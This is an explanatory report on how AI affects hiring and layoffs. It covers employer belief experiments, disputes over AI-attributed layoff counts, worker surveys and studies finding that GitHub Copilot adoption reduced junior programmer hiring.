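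Yotzov and colleagues compared the ordinary one-year forecasts of sales and employment from the executives they surveyed with what actually happened. A firm that predicted ten percentage points more employment growth than another ended up with about five points more. They regard this as a good record, and on average their surveys do follow national employment closely. But an individual executive's forecast is only a rough guide to what the firm will do. Forecasts about AI may be less accurate still, because they look three years ahead and executives are less familiar with AI than with sales and staffing.

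### An experiment on employers' beliefs

None of these surveys can show that a belief about AI causes a firm to hire fewer people, because executives who expect a lot from AI may also differ from others in ways that affect hiring. To test this, researchers have to change some employers' beliefs and not others'. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025) did this with German tax advisers between November 2024 and April 2025 in *Beliefs about Bots*.

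The researchers emailed every tax adviser on the official register and received 1,736 usable responses, mostly from small practices with a median of nine employees. Each adviser first estimated what share of the core tasks a computer could already do in four jobs: tax clerk, certified tax assistant, tax adviser and auditor. A randomly chosen control group then saw only their own estimates again. Three other groups saw theirs next to figures from the German employment agency's research institute, for either the two junior jobs, the two senior ones or all four.

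The institute's figures were 100% for clerks, 80% for assistants, 62% for advisers and 57% for auditors. Nearly all respondents had guessed lower. Those who saw all four figures raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points for clerks, 12 for assistants and 9 for the two senior jobs.

Brüll and colleagues found no detectable effect on how many people the advisers planned to hire or dismiss over the next three years. They also matched the advisers to Germany's largest collection of job adverts and found no change in the vacancies the advisers posted.

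The advisers did raise their forecasts of revenue growth by 1.6 percentage points and of profit growth by 2.6 points, but they raised their forecasts of wage growth by only 0.3 points. They were also about 5 points more likely to plan further staff training, up from 76%. Most seem to have concluded that the same staff would serve more clients.

The exception was firms that regularly used AI, where the information reduced plans both to dismiss people and to hire them. The hiring example and Huetsch's model predict this pattern, in which existing staff are safer and newcomers are worse off. The finding comes from a subgroup, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

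### Why the experiment and the surveys disagree

German tax practices have unusually strong reasons to keep hiring. In 2023, vacancies for tax clerks outnumbered unemployed clerks by more than 3.5 to one, so an employer who let a clerk go might struggle to replace them. The law sets many of the fees, so a practice that becomes more efficient earns more by taking on clients than by cutting prices. Certain filings legally require a licensed adviser. Several respondents also said that clients want to talk to a person and that some clients still bring in a year's receipts in a shoebox.

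The information also differed from what a chief executive hears about AI, because it concerned what computers can already do. Ordinary accounting software could do much of a clerk's work before generative AI. Advisers who learned that a clerk's job was 100% automatable could see clerks in the office still doing it. In the hiring example, the decision depends on how likely AI is to take the role soon, and a higher estimate of how many tasks are automatable need not change that probability much.

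Even if it did, most firms might not react. Suppose the information raised a manager's p from 10% to 23%. The expected gain from a trainee would fall from 12 to 8.1, but the manager would still hire. A change that small would alter decisions only for employers already close to the break-even point. An average across 1,736 practices could therefore hide a response among those few employers.

The tax experiment is good evidence against a large response by small tax practices, but it can't rule out the modest effect that most surveys predict. The executives in *Firm Data on AI*, for example, expected AI to reduce employment by an average of 0.7% over three years. Planned dismissals in the experiment varied so widely, with a standard deviation of about 25% of staff, that a change of well under one percentage point would have been almost impossible to detect.

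The two surveys were also more than a year apart. The last tax adviser answered in April 2025 and the German managers in summer 2026, and AI agents improved a great deal in between. British executives' forecasts had already become gloomier during 2025, from an expected 0.8% fall in employment in the spring to 1.4% by the winter.

Large companies may also be more inclined to act on expectations. They can freeze hundreds of posts with one decision, and their shareholders may want evidence that spending on AI is paying off. A tax practice with nine employees has no such shareholders to satisfy. No researcher has yet run a similar experiment at large companies, where surveys find the strongest expectations of cuts.

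### Hype or prudence?

Firms have to act on forecasts. A call centre that trains people for three years has to predict what the job will look like when they finish, and a manager who ignores AI is making a forecast too. Whether cutting jobs in anticipation of AI is a response to hype depends on where the manager's forecast came from and whether the evidence at the time supported it.

By that standard, many hiring freezes are defensible. A manager who can wait needs only a one-in-four chance that AI will take over the role within a year. For standardised work such as answering simple customer questions, that was a reasonable estimate at the end of 2025. For most office jobs, a chance above a half would have been much harder to justify. Even in March 2026, OpenAI's own agents were failing most two-to-four-hour tasks. A manager who halted all junior hiring then was probably relying on claims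 about how quickly AI would take over jobs that the evidence didn't support.

Layoffs made in anticipation of AI are harder to defend than hiring freezes, because the firm gives up trained people whose work it still needs. In a 2026 Fortune commentary, researchers who studied employee reviews, company accounts and layoff announcements reported that some firms laid people off before they had invested in AI. Some managers did so to show the returns they expected. The researchers also argued that such cuts make the remaining employees more negative about AI, and that employees' attitude toward AI is one of the best predictors of whether it will make them more productive. If they are right, early layoffs make the expected gains less likely.

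The consultancy Gartner surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. Of the companies trying out AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had cut staff, and Angelo (2026) reports that the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. The companies were reporting on themselves at a single point in time, and some returns may take years to arrive. But the survey doesn't support the idea that firms gain by cutting staff first. Some firms have since rehired for the posts they cut.

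A firm may have sound reasons to lay people off early, such as needing the money to pay for AI or saving on dismissal costs by spreading out the departures. In the example with ten surplus employees, though, spreading them out justifies dismissing only one person a year early, for a saving of 3.

A hiring freeze that makes sense for each firm can still leave an industry worse off. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* asks how firms will find the experienced people they say they will need if they stop training beginners. The call centre in the example counts only what a trainee is worth during their three years there, not what they would be worth to a later employer. So even a manager who estimates p accurately will turn away some trainees the industry would benefit from training.

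## How many of the layoffs blamed on AI were caused by it?

An employer that blames layoffs on AI may have already automated the work, expect to automate it later, need the saved wages to pay for AI, or be cutting jobs for some other reason. Announcements rarely make clear which is true, and the published totals of "AI layoffs" include all four kinds.

### Four reasons for the same announcement

Suppose the call centre with 100 agents announces that it is cutting 20 of them because of AI.

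| Kind of cut | What happened at the call centre | Would the 20 jobs have gone without AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A chatbot has answered a fifth of the calls for six months | No |
| Anticipatory cut | The manager expects a chatbot to answer a fifth of the calls next year | No |
| Cut to pay for AI | A chatbot contract costs $1 million a year, as much as 20 agents | No |
| AI washing | The centre lost a client that supplied a fifth of its calls | Yes |

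Only replacement requires a chatbot that works. An anticipatory cut requires a manager who believes it will work, and a cut to pay for AI requires only a signed contract. In all three cases, the agents would still have their jobs if AI didn't exist, so AI or beliefs about it caused the layoffs. With AI washing, the agents would have lost their jobs anyway because the company lost the client.

The market research firm Forrester uses the term "AI-washing" more broadly, applying it also to layoffs made prematurely in anticipation of AI's benefits, according to Zillman (2026), in *‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’*. That definition is useful for criticising executives who exaggerate, but less useful for working out what happened to workers, because it groups those who lost their jobs to a mistaken belief about AI with those who would have lost them regardless.

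Layoffs announced together can also have different causes. If a call centre dismisses 10 agents because it has lost business, 5 because a chatbot now does their work, and 5 to pay for the chatbot, AI caused half of the 20 layoffs. A count based on the announcement will record all 20 if the manager mentions only AI, and none if the manager mentions only the lost business.

Amazon's layoffs are hard to sort for this reason. In a June 2025 memo, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to reduce the number of office workers the company needed. In October Amazon announced 14,000 job cuts, which Jassy put down to culture and too many layers of management. It announced another 16,000 in January 2026, and soon afterwards said it would invest more than $200 billion that year, 60% more than in 2025, much of it in data centres for AI. The memo suggests that Amazon cut jobs because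 it expected AI to replace workers, the budget suggests that it cut them to pay for AI, and Jassy's October explanation suggests that AI had little to do with it.

The layoffs could not have paid for much of that investment. The 60% increase, to $200 billion, amounts to about $75 billion. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $200,000 a year, cutting them all would save $6 billion a year, or 8% of the increase. Amazon may still have hoped to reassure investors that it was saving money elsewhere, though its shares fell at first when it announced the spending.

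Sprout Social, which makes software for managing social media accounts, is a clearer case. In July 2026 its board approved cutting about 260 jobs, roughly a fifth of its staff, explicitly to move resources into AI products. The company was beating its own financial forecasts at the time, according to LinkUp's *AI Layoffs Show In Job Listings First*. Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, said in April that whether or not AI replaces the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles". Some of that money pays for other jobs. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its usual trend, but these jobs do little to help laid-off software salespeople and end when the buildings are finished.

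When Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed executives in December 2025, layoffs made in anticipation of AI were probably much more common than layoffs of workers AI had already replaced, but AI agents have improved a lot since then.

### How the counts work

The best-known count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that companies hire to help laid-off staff find new work. Each month it adds up the job cuts announced by US-based employers and groups them by the reason the employer gave, which it doesn't check. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) came out in October, but its headline figure only covers cuts through the end of July. The newest AI total, 142,393 for January to November, is in 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Challenger's December report. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) gives the number of cuts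 for all reasons over the same period.

| Period | Cuts that employers attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 54,836 | about 1.2 million | 4.5% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of announced cuts rose so much partly because the total fell. Employers announced 41% fewer cuts than in the first eleven months of 2025, and more than half of that drop came from the government, which had cut unusually many jobs that year. The number of cuts attributed to AI still grew about 2.6-fold.

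The number of layoffs that employers attribute to AI varies widely from month to month. Revell (2026), in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, reported that employers cited AI more often than any other reason in March, April and May. Then, from August to October, they attributed fewer than 9,000 cuts to it in total. AI systems were improving the whole time, so the monthly count is a poor guide to what AI can do. It depends heavily on when a few large companies announce layoffs and how they choose to explain them.

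A single company may have driven up November's total of job cuts attributed to AI. Procter & Gamble, an Ohio-based maker of household goods, said it would use automation to reduce its product-supply staff by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer goods companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble's plan probably accounts for most of both figures, and perhaps for most of the 20,992 cuts attributed to AI. If so, most of the people counted in November's AI total still have their jobs, and some may never be laid off, because the company has four years to shrink and can wait for people to retire or leave. Factory automation may also involve little of the kind of AI behind chatbots.

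Andy Challenger thinks the mix of companies blaming AI for layoffs changed in November. *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) quotes him as saying that consumer goods makers and insurers now cite AI, as well as technology companies, and connect it to long-term plans.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs economists count 208,000 layoffs attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. Challenger's total up to October is about 193,000, or 7% lower. Both counts depend on the reasons companies gave, so their similarity isn't evidence that AI caused the layoffs.

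Goldman also uses a model to estimate AI's net effect on employment. In June, its estimate was about 11,000 fewer jobs a month in the industries AI affects. Employers attributed about 16,000 announced job cuts a month to AI over the first seven months of the year. Part of the difference could be jobs that AI created, which the net estimate subtracts from the jobs lost. The rest could be announced cuts that had not happened yet or that had other causes.

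These numbers are small next to normal turnover in the US job market, where most employers let people go without announcing it. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that new claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in a week around the start of December, the lowest since 1969. Announced AI cuts averaged about 3,000 a week in 2026, less than 2% of that. Challenger's entire AI total since 2023, 214,218, is only slightly more than the number of new claims in that one week. Even if every company told the truth about why it cut jobs, announced AI layoffs could explain only a tiny part of US job loss.

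### What executives gain by naming AI

Ben May of Oxford Economics suspects that some companies want to make layoffs look like good news. Pointing to new technology sounds more forward-looking than admitting to the mistake of hiring too many people. Lisa Simon, chief economist at the labour data company Revelio Labs, has a similar suspicion, according to CBS News.

If investors like the explanation, a company's shares should rise when it announces AI layoffs. Mark Ma, a professor of business administration at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues tested this using hundreds of announcements about AI investment and layoffs that US public companies made over five years. Ma (2026) reports in *90% of executives say AI hasn’t boosted productivity* that the average share-price response to AI layoffs was close to zero. The response was negative or close to zero in more than half of cases.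 The payments company Block was an exception, as its shares jumped when it said it would cut staff because of AI.

This result counts against the idea that investors reliably reward AI layoffs. But executives could still gain from blaming AI, because investors might have reacted worse to another explanation. Suppose a company's shares fall 3% on the day it blames layoffs on falling sales, while a similar company's shares don't move when it blames AI. Blaming AI would then have spared the second company a 3% fall, even though the average response to AI layoffs is zero. Testing for AI washing would mean comparing similar layoffs that companies explained differently. Executives also choose their explanation before they know how investors will react, and they may remember Block better than the companies whose shares barely moved.

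Blaming layoffs on AI also does harm inside the company. Ma and colleagues analysed millions of Glassdoor reviews and found that employees' view of AI worsened sharply when companies announced AI layoffs. Comments about AI were much more negative than the reviews as a whole, and comments about job security were the most negative of all. In about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors, managers sounded consistently optimistic about AI, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity.

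Employees' attitudes were linked to productivity, but productivity could be shaping attitudes, since people at a thriving company have less reason to fear AI. The fall in sentiment after layoffs is stronger evidence of harm because it comes from comparing attitudes before and after an event. Some of the fall may still reflect the layoffs themselves, since people who have just watched colleagues leave are likely to be gloomier about most things.

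A company that blames AI for layoffs that had another cause risks turning its staff against the tools it wants them to use. It may still benefit if frightened workers ask for less pay. AI washing could then produce a threat effect even though AI did not cause the layoffs.

Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour data company Lightcast, says the data don't show AI replacing workers "en masse". She and Andy Challenger advise companies to start with a specific problem and a way to measure whether AI helps. Human Resources Director says that if a company can't identify the work its plan will change, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. By that standard, the call centre would have to show which calls its chatbot now answers. A company that cuts jobs in anticipation of AI might fail the same test even if it sincerely expects a great deal from AI, because it may not have worked out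 the details.

### What workers report

Researchers can ask workers instead of relying on company announcements. Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist at the College of the Holy Cross, had the polling company YouGov survey 1,250 employed Americans between 30 July and 4 August 2026. The survey asked whether they had "lost a job due to AI" since 2023, for example because AI had automated its tasks. About 3% said yes, about 95% said no, and the rest were unsure. About 6% said they had taken a job that did not exist before AI, and about 9% reported a promotion or other advancement that they connected to AI.

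The survey's three per cent would be about 4.9 million of the 163 million Americans in work, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). That is more than 25 times the number of job losses companies had linked to AI since May 2023, which stood at just over 180,000 by mid-August, according to The Irish Times' *Is AI really responsible for recent job cuts?* (2026).

Small employers don't usually announce layoffs, so workers should report more losses than companies do. But survey error could also account for much of the gap. Sampling alone gives a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. People also sometimes misread a question or click the wrong answer, and these mistakes distort the result a lot when few people should be answering yes. If 2% of those who had never lost a job to AI said yes by mistake, the true share would be about 1%, or 1.6 million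 people.

Workers also may not know why they lost their jobs, as Dixon acknowledges. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employed American adults in February, and only 1% of those who had been laid off named AI as the main reason. That is hard to reconcile with Dixon's result. Even if all 1,250 people in his sample had been laid off at some point, about 13 would have named AI as the main reason at Gallup's rate, but roughly 38 said they had lost a job to it.

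The wording of the questions probably explains some of the difference. Gallup asked for the main reason, while Dixon's question also covered cases where AI was one of several causes. Someone whose employer "restructured" to pay for AI could reasonably answer no to Gallup and yes to Dixon. Gallup acknowledges that its figure may understate AI's indirect influence through restructuring and cost-cutting. Employers also announced far more layoffs they attributed to AI in the spring, after Gallup finished its survey.

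A third survey got a much higher figure. In July, the CV company ResumeGenius surveyed 1,000 laid-off Americans through an online panel, and 53% believed that AI or automation had contributed to their layoff (O'Bannon, 2026, *53% of Laid-Off Workers Believe AI Played a Role*). That 53% is made up of 31% who only suspected it and 22% whose employer had confirmed it.

A commercial online panel is weaker evidence than Gallup's much larger survey, and laid-off workers who follow the news have good reason to suspect AI whether or not it played a part. But if even some of their suspicions are correct, employers sometimes don't disclose that AI caused a layoff. That would lower the announced total, which AI washing inflates.

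Dixon surveyed only people with jobs, so his figure leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still looking for another. Including them would probably change the figure only slightly. About 4% of the US workforce is unemployed, and if one in ten unemployed people had lost a job to AI, the figure would rise from 3% to about 3.3%. The survey also missed people who had stopped looking for work, and there is no good estimate of how many of them left because of AI.

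### Jobs that nobody advertised

Suppose 25 of the call centre's 100 agents leave each year for ordinary reasons, and the manager stops replacing them because a chatbot can take the calls. A year later the centre has 75 agents, but it has laid nobody off and has nothing to announce, so Challenger and Goldman count no AI layoffs. The agents who left chose to go, so they would truthfully answer no to Dixon's question. The people who would have filled those 25 jobs never saw them advertised and have no way of knowing that they missed out because of AI.

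Companies that announce layoffs have often stopped hiring first. LinkUp, which sells data on job adverts, found that Sprout Social's openings had disappeared long before the company announced its cuts. At the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, the number of art and design jobs began to fall before the larger cuts. These are only a few companies, and the pattern doesn't show whether AI was the cause, because a firm planning layoffs for any reason would normally stop hiring first. But it does mean that announced layoffs understate how many jobs a company has removed.

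British executives expected about two thirds of AI's reduction in their staff to come from hiring less. If the same were true of American cuts, there would be two unfilled jobs for every layoff that AI caused. If AI caused all of the layoffs in Goldman's figure of 208,000, this rough calculation would add about 416,000 unfilled jobs, for a total of 624,000, or about 0.4% of American employment.

If AI caused only a third of the announced layoffs, the total would be 208,000 again. So the count would overstate the jobs AI had removed only if AI washing accounted for more than two thirds of those layoffs. Nobody has measured that share for American firms that have already made cuts.

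## What happened to hiring where firms really used AI?

Researchers can't count the jobs that firms never advertised, but they can compare hiring at firms that bought an AI tool and firms that didn't. This comparison is difficult because firms that buy AI early are unusual. Semafor cites a study by Ramp, the expense-management company, in which firms using AI grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting it. AI may have helped them grow, or growing firms may buy more software.

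Raymond and Dillon's *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026) shows that comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that didn't can mislead. It studies 5,414 multinational firms that could buy GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, from January 2023. The firms that later bought it had hired very quickly in 2021 and slowed sharply in 2022, before it went on sale. Comparing them with firms that never bought it, before and after ChatGPT came out, suggests that AI cut hiring of technical staff by about 10% but raised the number of people employed by almost 7%. The 2021 boom explains much of both results, because the buyers' hiring had further to fall and the people they hired during the boom were still on the payroll.

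### Contract dates as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon got round this problem by using the dates of contract reviews, which firms had set before Copilot for businesses existed. All the firms already used GitHub, the Microsoft-owned platform where programmers store and review code, and regularly reviewed their contracts with its sales staff. At large firms, a new tool needs approval from the legal, security and purchasing teams. A contract review brings those people together anyway, which makes it an easy time to buy. A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore tended to get Copilot sooner than one with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans.

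A year after their review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still awaiting review. Each month, they were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical staff (people who build, test, secure or support software).

That 7.6% is an average over all the firms, including many that would have made the same choice about Copilot whenever their review took place. Suppose reviews lead 20 of every 100 firms to buy Copilot, and hiring across all 100 falls by 6%. If the other 80 didn't change their hiring, the 20 must have cut theirs by 30%. Using this method on quarterly data, Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell by 29% at firms that adopted Copilot because of their review, from about 55 people a quarter to 39.

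The margin of error for the 29% estimate runs from a fall of about 61% to a rise of 9%. The 7.6% estimate is more certain, though only just statistically significant.

The scaling also assumes that a review affected hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot. If firms set their budgets at the same time, for example, they might have cut hiring anyway. But reviews that took place before Copilot went on sale had no effect on technical hiring. Firms also didn't hire fewer accountants after the later reviews, which they probably would have in a general hiring freeze. The results barely changed when Raymond and Dillon allowed trends to differ by firm size and industry. These checks make Copilot the most likely cause.

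### Fewer beginners, but no more departures

Firms shrank by hiring less, not by getting rid of people. They advertised 14% fewer technical jobs, while the estimated change in departures, including resignations and dismissals, was small and indistinguishable from zero. Adverts stayed up for about as long as before, and they would probably have stayed up longer if firms had been struggling to find people with AI skills.

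Raymond and Dillon also found no detectable change in the total number of technical staff, but a year is too short for slower hiring to change that number much. The average firm employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. Hiring 7.6% fewer would leave it with 16 fewer people after a year, or 2% of its technical staff. The estimated fall was 1.6%, which is close to that but too small to distinguish from zero. The slow effect of hiring on staff numbers may also help explain why so few executives in the central banks' surveys said AI had changed theirs. Even the 29% fall in hiring amounts to less than 0.2% of the average firm's workforce each quarter.

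To see where firms had cut hiring, Raymond and Dillon used an AI model to estimate from LinkedIn job descriptions how much of each technical role was coding. The share ranged from 47% for software engineers to 5% for design engineers, who mostly work on physical products. Firms cut hiring in roles that were both junior and code-heavy. Among firms that adopted Copilot because of their review, hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40%, with no detectable change for experienced software engineers or for systems and infrastructure engineers. The share of junior technical recruits who started in a code-heavy role fell from 72% to 52%.

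Firms may not want more beginners, even though experiments have found that beginners gain the most speed from AI on individual tasks. Raymond and Dillon suggest that a beginner's coding tasks are easy to separate from other work, hand over and check. An experienced engineer also designs systems and is responsible for other people's work, and with Copilot may do the coding that used to go to a junior colleague.

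Firms also became choosier about experienced software engineers. New recruits had about 1.3 more years of experience and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Firms hired about 13% fewer experienced engineers from outside but filled as many of these jobs internally as before. Raymond and Dillon found no sign that firms moved hiring to India, where many of them employ programmers, though that estimate is very imprecise.

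Other research on firms also found a drop in junior employment. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) used online CVs to study firms that had advertised for people to help bring in generative AI. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) reports that junior employment at these firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters of early 2023. Slower hiring explained the fall, and senior employment held up. These firms chose when to adopt AI, so part of the difference could reflect how well they were already doing.

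The Copilot that firms bought between 2023 and mid-2025 mostly suggested code as a programmer typed and answered questions about it. This tool was much weaker than today's agents, but it was enough to reduce junior hiring. The estimate of its effect is probably a poor guide to what agents are doing now, since they could also replace more of an experienced engineer's work. But some managers may have expected too much of Copilot, and Raymond and Dillon can't tell how much of the drop in hiring came from real savings and how much from those expectations.

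The firms were also large and old, with an average of about 8,000 employees and 47 years in business. A start-up might respond to cheaper programming by writing more software and hiring more programmers. Some of the beginners whom large firms turned away may have found jobs at smaller ones, so the 40% does not measure the loss of junior programming jobs across the economy.

### How much of the slump came from Copilot

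Technical hiring at all the firms in the study fell from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024, coincidentally also a 29% drop. Raymond and Dillon calculated how much of that drop was due to Copilot under three assumptions.

| Assumption about who cut hiring because of Copilot | Hires lost per firm each quarter | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|
| Every firm, by the small average effect of a review | 1.7 | 10% |
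| Only the adopters who bought it because of a review | 3 | 19% |
| Every adopter, by as much as those firms | 8.1 | 51% |

They conclude that wider contractions in these occupations explain at least half of the fall. Monthly hiring of technical staff also fell at firms that never bought Copilot, from 2.7% of the workforce in January 2022 to 1.8% in December 2024, which supports this view.

Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that "at least half" is not a strict limit. Firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have cut hiring more than the others, or less. Higher interest rates, the end of pandemic over-hiring and a change in how the United States taxes software research probably all contributed to the rest of the fall, and AI in other forms may also have contributed. For example, if a firm never bought Copilot but stopped hiring juniors after its managers read about ChatGPT,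 those lost jobs would count as part of the wider contraction.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Most researchers can't see which firms bought an AI tool, so they compare occupations or industries by exposure.

The best-known example is the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the employment gap among young workers in jobs exposed to AI grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

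In the full study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth. They then repeated the comparison among occupations that were alike in other ways.

| What the comparison allows for | How far employment of 22–25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell behind, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 percentage points |
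| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| All three | 8.0, not clearly different from zero |

Allowing for interest rates or remote work makes little difference to the gap, but allowing for education halves it. The job market for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that people learn at university, in which case allowing for education hides part of AI's effect. If AI cut hiring of junior accountants and junior analysts equally, for example, comparing them with each other would show no effect, while comparing them with waiters would show a large one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, so a general slump in graduate hiring is less likely to be the whole explanation.

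Brynjolfsson and colleagues found another sign of AI's influence in records of how people use Claude. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where people mainly hand whole tasks to AI, and the link between this kind of use and falling employment weakened steadily with age. Interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. The evidence is less clear for occupations where people mainly use AI as an aid, where employment was flat or rising in the main results but the pattern was mixed with newer records.

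The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, after adjusting for changes in each firm's overall hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasise a simpler comparison, partly because it requires no modelling choices. After they improved their data, the adjusted estimates still had the same direction but depended more on modelling choices. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Their sample includes only firms present throughout the period and has more large firms and more exposed jobs than the economy as a whole.

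Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, found similar results in government records that link workers to their employers. Tucker compared combinations of industry and state, such as finance in Ohio, by how exposed their jobs were to AI. In the most exposed fifth, employment of 22–24-year-olds fell by 12% in the two and a half years after ChatGPT came out, mainly because hiring dropped suddenly. Employment in that age group stayed stable in less exposed industries.

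The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but a firm that has shrunk can have the same rate while hiring fewer people. For example, a firm with 100 young workers that hires 50 a year has a hiring rate of 50%. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 44, the rate is still 50%, but six fewer people get a job there each year.

Tucker also tested the interest-rate explanation and found that exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to surprise rate changes. Such changes might account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. But some of the trends began to shift around the start of the pandemic, so the exposed and less exposed groups were not moving in parallel before AI arrived.

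### Did hiring fall before AI arrived?

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) argue in *Looking for the Ladder* that researchers have mistaken an ordinary slump for an effect of AI. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI, but anyone with the same data can check their main point. In 238 million American job adverts, they found that those for the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, then fell sharply for the rest of the year. The fall began just as interest rates started to rise, months before ChatGPT came out. Exposed jobs are common in finance, information and professional services, which the two economists consider especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

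They also doubt that firms could have reacted to ChatGPT so fast. Almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software engineering and customer service had happened by June 2023. OpenAI didn't release a version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. At the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large American businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

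Raymond and Dillon's results support this objection. Copilot went on sale to businesses in January 2023, and hiring began to fall about five months after a firm's review, so firms that used AI could hardly have caused a large drop by mid-2023. The sudden fall in hiring that Tucker found also came too early for AI use to explain it. It could have come from the wider slump or from managers who expected AI to change these jobs soon.

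Iscenko and Curto Millet also point out that a hiring freeze affecting all ages equally would appear to harm only young workers. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stopped hiring for a year and dismissed nobody, it would end the year with no 22-year-olds, and its 25-year-olds would have turned 26. The number of workers aged 22 to 25 would have fallen by a quarter, while every older group would have stayed the same size because younger workers had moved up into it.

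The same arithmetic weakens one argument that AI caused the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. But a single drop in hiring in 2022 could produce a gap that widened until 2026. An occupation that usually hires 25 people aged 22 each year would have about 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If hiring fell to 20 a year and stayed there, it would have 95 workers in this age group after one year, 90 after two and 80 after four, when the number would stop falling. If the gap keeps widening through 2027, a single drop in 2022 will no longer explain it.

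Ageing can't explain why hiring fell more in exposed jobs, though. Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates, but their evidence is mainly that the dates match and that exposed jobs are common in industries sensitive to rates. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, the gap between exposed and other jobs hardly changed. The end of the pandemic hiring boom may better explain the decline in 2022. But by that November, young workers in exposed jobs had only returned to about their pre-pandemic position relative to others, so the end of the boom does less to explain why they then fell below it.

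*Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Liberty Street Economics, May 2026) reported similar findings from the New York Fed. Job adverts for exposed occupations started falling behind those for other occupations before 2022, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, adverts for junior and senior jobs moved roughly together, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI mainly replaces beginners.

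Job adverts are an imperfect measure of hiring because a firm can leave one up without filling the post. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that AI may encourage this by making adverts easier to write. But if every firm that bought Copilot had cut its hiring of junior programmers by 40%, junior adverts should have fallen noticeably faster than senior ones. The New York Fed's results are therefore a reason to prefer the lower estimates, which attribute 10% to 19% of the slump to Copilot. An effect of that size would be easy to miss in a comparison of whole occupations.

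*AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior* (Liu and Webber, 2026), a Federal Reserve study from August, measured AI adoption instead of exposure and found no fall in job adverts at firms or in industries that used more AI. Liu and Webber counted all adverts together, and they note that a firm could advertise fewer jobs in one occupation and more in another. Technical workers make up 12.6% of staff at the firms that Raymond and Dillon studied. If they account for a similar share of adverts, a 14% fall in technical adverts would reduce the total by less than 2%. Similarly, the 19% gap among young workers amounts to little more than 1% of the jobs in the payroll data, because so few workers are that young. Liu and Webber's result is good evidence against a broad collapse in hiring, but it provides little information about beginners in exposed jobs.

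Some of the occupations now at risk were growing slowly long before AI. Gan used an AI model to rate thousands of work tasks by whether they involve producing something, such as a draft or a calculation, or judging whether it is correct. White-collar occupations with more of the first kind of task have grown more slowly in every period since 2012, with no break in the trend after 2022. But the link between slow growth and a standard measure of AI exposure became stronger after 2022, which Gan says doesn't prove that AI was the cause. Gan also cites research by Lambert and Schindler in which the effect of AI exposure on hiring often disappeared once they accounted for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same measure to account for remote work in their payroll data, most of the gap remained.

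The exposure studies can show that young people in exposed jobs are doing worse than others, but not how much of the difference comes from AI. Raymond and Dillon's study is better evidence on the cause because it compares firms at the same point in the slump. It suggests that AI reduced hiring of junior programmers, adding to a larger fall that had already begun.

### The 1.5 million missing jobs

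Programmers are only a small part of the white-collar workforce. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies jobs and skills, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the American economy was missing about 1.5 million white-collar jobs. White-collar employment was about 31.9 million, compared with 33.4 million if it had kept to its 2005–2019 path (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The researchers say the gap comes from people firms never hired, and that AI is one possible reason.

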